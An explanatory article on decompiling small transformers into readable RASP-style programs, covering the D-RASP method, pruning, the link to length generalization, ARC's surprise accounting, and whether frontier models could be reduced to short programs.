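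Turning a program into a network is easier than the reverse. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, converts RASP code into transformer weights. Most attempts to recover programs from networks used networks that Tracr had produced or that were designed to be easy to interpret. One exception was MIPS, which Michaud and others published in 2024. It converts small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, into Python code, and it succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks.

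Huang and colleagues work with ordinary transformers and their own dialect, D-RASP (the D is for "decompiled"). A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. It then uses four operations:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score, which it gets from a table. This is how an attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on.
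- `aggregate` converts those scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of a variable over the positions so far.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` uses another table to convert a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

### Translating a network exactly

The first step translates the whole network, without simplifying anything. The main obstacle is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer. It divides by the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream, which varies from token to token, so one can't simply multiply the weights of successive layers together. The method therefore assumes that a constant can replace the division with almost no effect on the outputs:

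(x − x̄) γ / √(σ² + ε) + β  →  (x − x̄) γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ, γ′ and β are fixed parameters. Larger models might be able to meet this condition, because researchers have previously fine-tuned trained language models to do so with little loss of performance.

Once layer normalization is replaced with a linear step, the attention scores can be split into separate terms. In the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part. Each score is a product of two such sums, so it has four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table. Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement of layer normalization is exact, the program has the same outputs as the network.

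However, the program grows exponentially with depth. Suppose a layer with H heads starts with v variables. Each head needs v² `select` lines, one for every pair of variables, and v `aggregate` lines. The old variables remain available and each head adds a new version of every one, for a total of (1 + H)v variables. Splitting the MLP into one function per variable then doubles that number. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the next layer needs about a hundred times as many lines.

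| Layers, with four heads each | Variables at the end | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The one-layer program has 4 × (2² + 2) = 24 lines for attention, 10 for the MLP, 20 to project the variables, and 2 for a constant term and the final prediction.

At 40 bytes a line, the four-layer translation would take 648 megabytes even without its tables. The 256-wide network it came from takes about 13 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, assuming the usual GPT-2 proportions. By the same formula, a network with K3's 93 layers and four heads in each would need about 10¹⁸⁵ lines. K3 differs from GPT-2 in ways the proof doesn't cover, so this figure only illustrates how the length grows. Nearly all of that length is redundant, because a short script could generate every line from the weights, but an exact translation is still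 no easier to read than the weights.

### Cutting the program down

Most of the lines don't matter, so the second step removes them. To avoid writing out 16 million lines first, the researchers prune in three rounds, first removing connections between whole components, then individual routes through several layers, and then individual `select` lines. Each candidate for removal has an adjustable gate that replaces its signal with a constant when closed. Training keeps the KL divergence between the pruned and original networks low while penalizing open gates. A stronger penalty gives a shorter program that matches the original network less well, and the researchers keep the shortest one that matches on at least 90% of inputs.

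One task is to find the most frequent letter in a string. The four-layer network has about four times as many weights as the one-layer network, and its translation has 16,201,616 lines instead of 56, but pruning reduces both translations to the same three lines. The first line averages `token` over the input, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses these shares as scores, ignoring special markers, and the third turns the scores into probabilities.

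In the last step, software tries to replace the remaining tables with named patterns. For example, if a table has large values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, `k==q`, meaning "the same token", can replace the list of numbers. The library has seven kinds of table pattern, including "the position before" and "every third position", and a few functions that can replace MLPs. The software accepts a pattern if the program still matches the network well enough. It simplifies the other tables by pushing their entries toward zero and then toward whole numbers.

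For a network that copies lists that have no repeated items, named patterns replaced every table. The network's first attention step stores, at each position, the token from the previous position. The second finds the position whose stored token matches the current one and outputs the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just output 23, it finds the position after 23 and outputs 6. This mechanism is called an induction head, and researchers have also found it in real language models.

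### One program, line by line

Another network takes strings of brackets nested at most four deep and has to list every symbol that could come next. The possibilities are an opening bracket, a closing bracket and a marker for the end of the string. With clearer variable names, its program is:

```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = element_wise_op(shares)
logits = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
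prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

Suppose the input so far is `(()`, preceded by a start marker. In the first line, the empty list `s=[]` means no `select` operation favors any position, so all four tokens count equally. The result is 50% opening brackets, 25% closing brackets and 25% start markers.

The second line turns the shares into a score for each possible next symbol. Huang and colleagues worked out the rule by running the function on sample inputs. An opening bracket gets a positive score if there are fewer than four unclosed brackets, a closing bracket if there is at least one, and the end marker if there are none. The number of unclosed brackets can be calculated from the shares only because the start marker occurs exactly once. It equals the opening brackets' share minus the closing brackets' share, divided by the start marker's share. In this example, the count is (50% − 25%)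 / 25% = 1, so either kind of bracket may follow but the string can't end.

The third line passes each score to the matching output, and the fourth converts each score into a yes-or-no answer for its symbol. A softmax would be wrong when several symbols are allowed, because it raises one symbol's probability only by lowering the others'. The program agrees with the network on 99% of inputs.

A reader can follow all of this, but the second line still contains a trained MLP because no pattern in the library matched it. With the usual GPT-2 proportions, an MLP for a network this wide has about 524,000 weights, or 2.1 megabytes at 32 bits each. A person could replace it with three comparisons in well under a kilobyte. Most of the reduction in program length would come from writing rules for observed functions in this way, a step the method leaves to the reader.

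### When the method works

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find programs mainly for networks that still worked on the longer inputs. A short rule such as "count the letters" applies at any length, while a collection of special cases learned from short strings probably doesn't.

The results mostly fit this. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to longer inputs. The exceptions were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and determining whether a string has an even number of 1s. In the main comparison, the method decompiled every network that generalized and none that didn't. The researchers also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, like the nested brackets. Fourteen of these networks generalized,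 and the method decompiled nine of them and none of the other three.

The link between generalizing and being decompilable isn't perfect. When the researchers retrained eight of the networks with ten random seeds each, they decompiled at least three networks that had not generalized and failed on at least three that had. The five failures among the formal languages came from the assumption about layer normalization, so they aren't evidence that no short program exists. For example, the method handled brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed at 3, and depth 3 is unlikely to need a fundamentally longer program.

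Some other failures are more worrying for anyone hoping to decompile a language model. Six networks were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, so the researchers tried again, requiring the programs to match these networks only on short inputs. This worked for three of them. For the other three, the simplified networks matched almost none of the original outputs, even though the originals did a simple task almost perfectly. Language models may process much of their text in ways that are similarly hard to simplify.

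An input counts toward the 90% bar only if the program matches the network's answer at every scored position, which is stricter than matching 90% of individual tokens. The 861-gigabyte rounded copy of K3 matches the original on 90.4% of individual tokens, but if its errors were independent, it would match all of a 20-token answer only about 13% of the time. The bar is loose in other respects, because it doesn't cover the probabilities behind the chosen answer and it applies before the software names the tables. Two of the published programs fell to 80% and 86% after that step.

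Where the method works, the programs are fairly stable across random seeds. Ten networks trained with different seeds to find the most frequent letter gave seven different pruned graphs but only one program. This suggests that some of the variation between networks, and between their circuits, comes from where a mechanism is located rather than what it does.

### What a line count leaves out

A named pattern such as `k==q` takes the same few bytes whether the vocabulary has 20 tokens or 160,000. But in the published programs, named patterns replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions. The rest are still defined by their own numbers.

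One of the formal languages consists of some a's followed by some b's, then c's, d's and e's. Its program has two lines. The first uses a table to find which symbols can follow the current one, and the second converts the result into yes-or-no answers. The table is tiny because the language has only five letters. With K3's vocabulary, the same two lines would need a table of 160,000 × 160,000 = 25.6 billion entries. At 4 bits each, the entries would take up 12.8 gigabytes, as much space as 320 million lines of code, and the program would still predict each token only from the one before it.

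All the knowledge is in the table. The program's line count stays the same however many facts the table holds, so a small count doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that facts are harder to shorten than procedures.

Tables get much larger when a program combines tokens. One network copies strings in which single symbols may repeat but pairs don't. Its program has nine lines, one of which compares the last three tokens at one position with the last three at another. With 16 symbols, there are 16³ = 4,096 possible triples, so the table for that line has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million entries, about ten times the number of weights in the network. With K3's vocabulary, it would have about 10³¹ entries.

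At step 3,300 of training, the same network used a simpler method. It matched the two tokens of a pair separately and added the results, which needs no table of triples. The program for this method also has nine lines, and the network was as accurate then as it was later. A decompiled program therefore describes how a network happens to do a task, and a far shorter program may produce the same outputs.

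The original weights take up less space because they represent such tables as products of smaller matrices. K3's token vectors, for instance, contain 160,000 × 7,168 = 1.15 billion numbers, and every table that involves tokens can share them. Multiplying the matrices out makes a table readable, because each row and column is then labeled with a token, but a single token-by-token table contains 160,000² = 25.6 billion numbers, 22 times as many as all the token vectors.

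If K3 could do 100,000 algorithmic tasks, each with a ten-line program, the code would take 40 megabytes at 40 bytes per line. If every program also needed one full token-by-token table, the tables would take 1.28 petabytes, about 800 times the K3 download. Both figures are extrapolations from an assumed number of tasks. The tables would be almost entirely redundant, since they can all be computed from K3's weights. The 40-megabyte figure assumes that somebody has found a short rule to replace every table.

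### Whether a frontier model has a short program

Some researchers hope to eventually replace neural networks with code. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and turn it into programs, so that computers can prove the programs meet safety requirements. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the related hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

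The decompiled networks support this view for simple tasks. Language models also generalize, answering questions and writing code that did not appear in their training data, so they presumably contain many short rules. The whole program could still be very long if stored facts make up most of it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They doubt that anyone could reduce a model with terabytes of weights to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If someone could, they say, it might suggest that the model was needlessly complex and could be orders of magnitude more efficient. They compare AI models with the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns because tracing every molecule or neuron is hopeless. They recommend studying AI models in the same way, through patterns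 of activity across many neurons.

They are surely right about the kilobyte, but a useful program could be much longer. Nobody holds the Linux kernel's 42.6 million lines in short-term memory, yet engineers can find the part they need and change it. The suggestion that a shorter program would make the large model unnecessary is also weak, because gradient descent may need a large network to find the short program. The four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter is far larger than its three-line program, and in the experiments on requential coding, larger models reached a given loss with shorter codes.

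Their point about rare cases is stronger. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule works, and that compression loses these cases first. These cases matter a great deal for safety. A program that matches a network on 90% of inputs could be wrong on the unusual inputs that someone needs to check. A program for K3 would have to either include the exceptions, which would make it longer, or state a tolerance that allows it to get them wrong.

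### Explanations that need not be short or readable

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants explanations that computers can use to estimate how a network will behave, whether or not people can read them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes them as mathematical rather than written in natural language. ARC doesn't require proofs, because a proof about a large network would have to account for every way its parts might interact, including accidental ones. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

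ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices the explanation had to get right, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be if nothing outside the explanation contributed to it.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

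| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the total surprise across the 256 outputs to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The full pattern shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE and the total falls to 0 bits.

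Like description length, this measure adds the bits in an explanation to the bits the explanation leaves unexplained, but it doesn't give the length of an equivalent program. The 23 bits describe how the two halves are related, without specifying which gates are in them. Rebuilding the circuit would take 21 more bits, because its designer made 7 random choices between AND and OR and 14 about where to put NOT gates. But a program with the same outputs as the circuit only has to return TRUE. An explanation of why a network behaves as it does can therefore be longer than the shortest program with the same behavior.

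The measure doesn't limit an explanation's length. ARC says the obvious explanation of a network that has memorized facts is a lookup table. An explanation that uses a general rule may have lower total surprise if the network generalizes, but if no explanation does better, the table is good enough. For a model that consisted mostly of unrelated facts, an explanation could be about as long as everything the model had stored. ARC also allows for weights that have no explanation beyond being tuned to an average in the data, and gives the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an example.

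Surprise accounting is still an informal framework. ARC says it lacks many details, and nobody has used it to measure a language model. ARC's experience with tiny networks gives little reason to expect that soon. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers don't think the field is close to fully understanding them. *AlgZoo* suggests that understanding networks with a few hundred parameters probably needs to become easy before anyone can fully understand a model with billions. This doesn't contradict the results with decompiled programs, because ARC's standard for full understanding is more demanding than matching a network's answers on most inputs, which is all those programs have to do.

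There may also be short programs that nobody can recover from the finished weights. In a later post, an ARC researcher points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible. It could scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no such method could find the short program by inspecting them. Ordinary training presumably doesn't produce anything so extreme, but the possibility rules out a general guarantee that a short program can be found. ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to the network.

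The same researcher suggests describing a network by a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. For AlphaZero, the first would be a short script that repeats all of its training before producing a move. A decompiled program would come later in the series, because it runs without repeating the training.

### Programs for parts of a language model

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data is so varied and the program would have to cover such things as grammar and world knowledge. But they think a language model might contain short sub-programs for individual algorithmic tasks, as induction heads suggest. Their method would need further work to find these sub-programs, because it applies to networks that encode positions as GPT-2 does, and most current models encode them differently.

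Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide some evidence about how such sub-programs vary between models. They developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. The test changes parts of each model in ways that don't affect the task, then checks whether the two models' internal activity is as similar as that of two versions of one model. They first tried it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six different RASP programs for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. The test could tell the programs apart, although all 600 networks did the task with at least 96% accuracy.

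They then applied it to models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a simple language task. Each sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters seemed to use the same algorithm as one with 160 million. If this is common, the program for a task need not get longer as the model grows, and researchers could extract it from the smaller model. But earlier work found that larger models use more components to carry out the same algorithm, so their circuits may still grow.

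Predicting the next token in ordinary text is much harder to reduce to a program. Sun and Toneva point out that writing a symbolic algorithm for this task is difficult, and that someone searching for the relevant circuit may conclude that the entire model matters.
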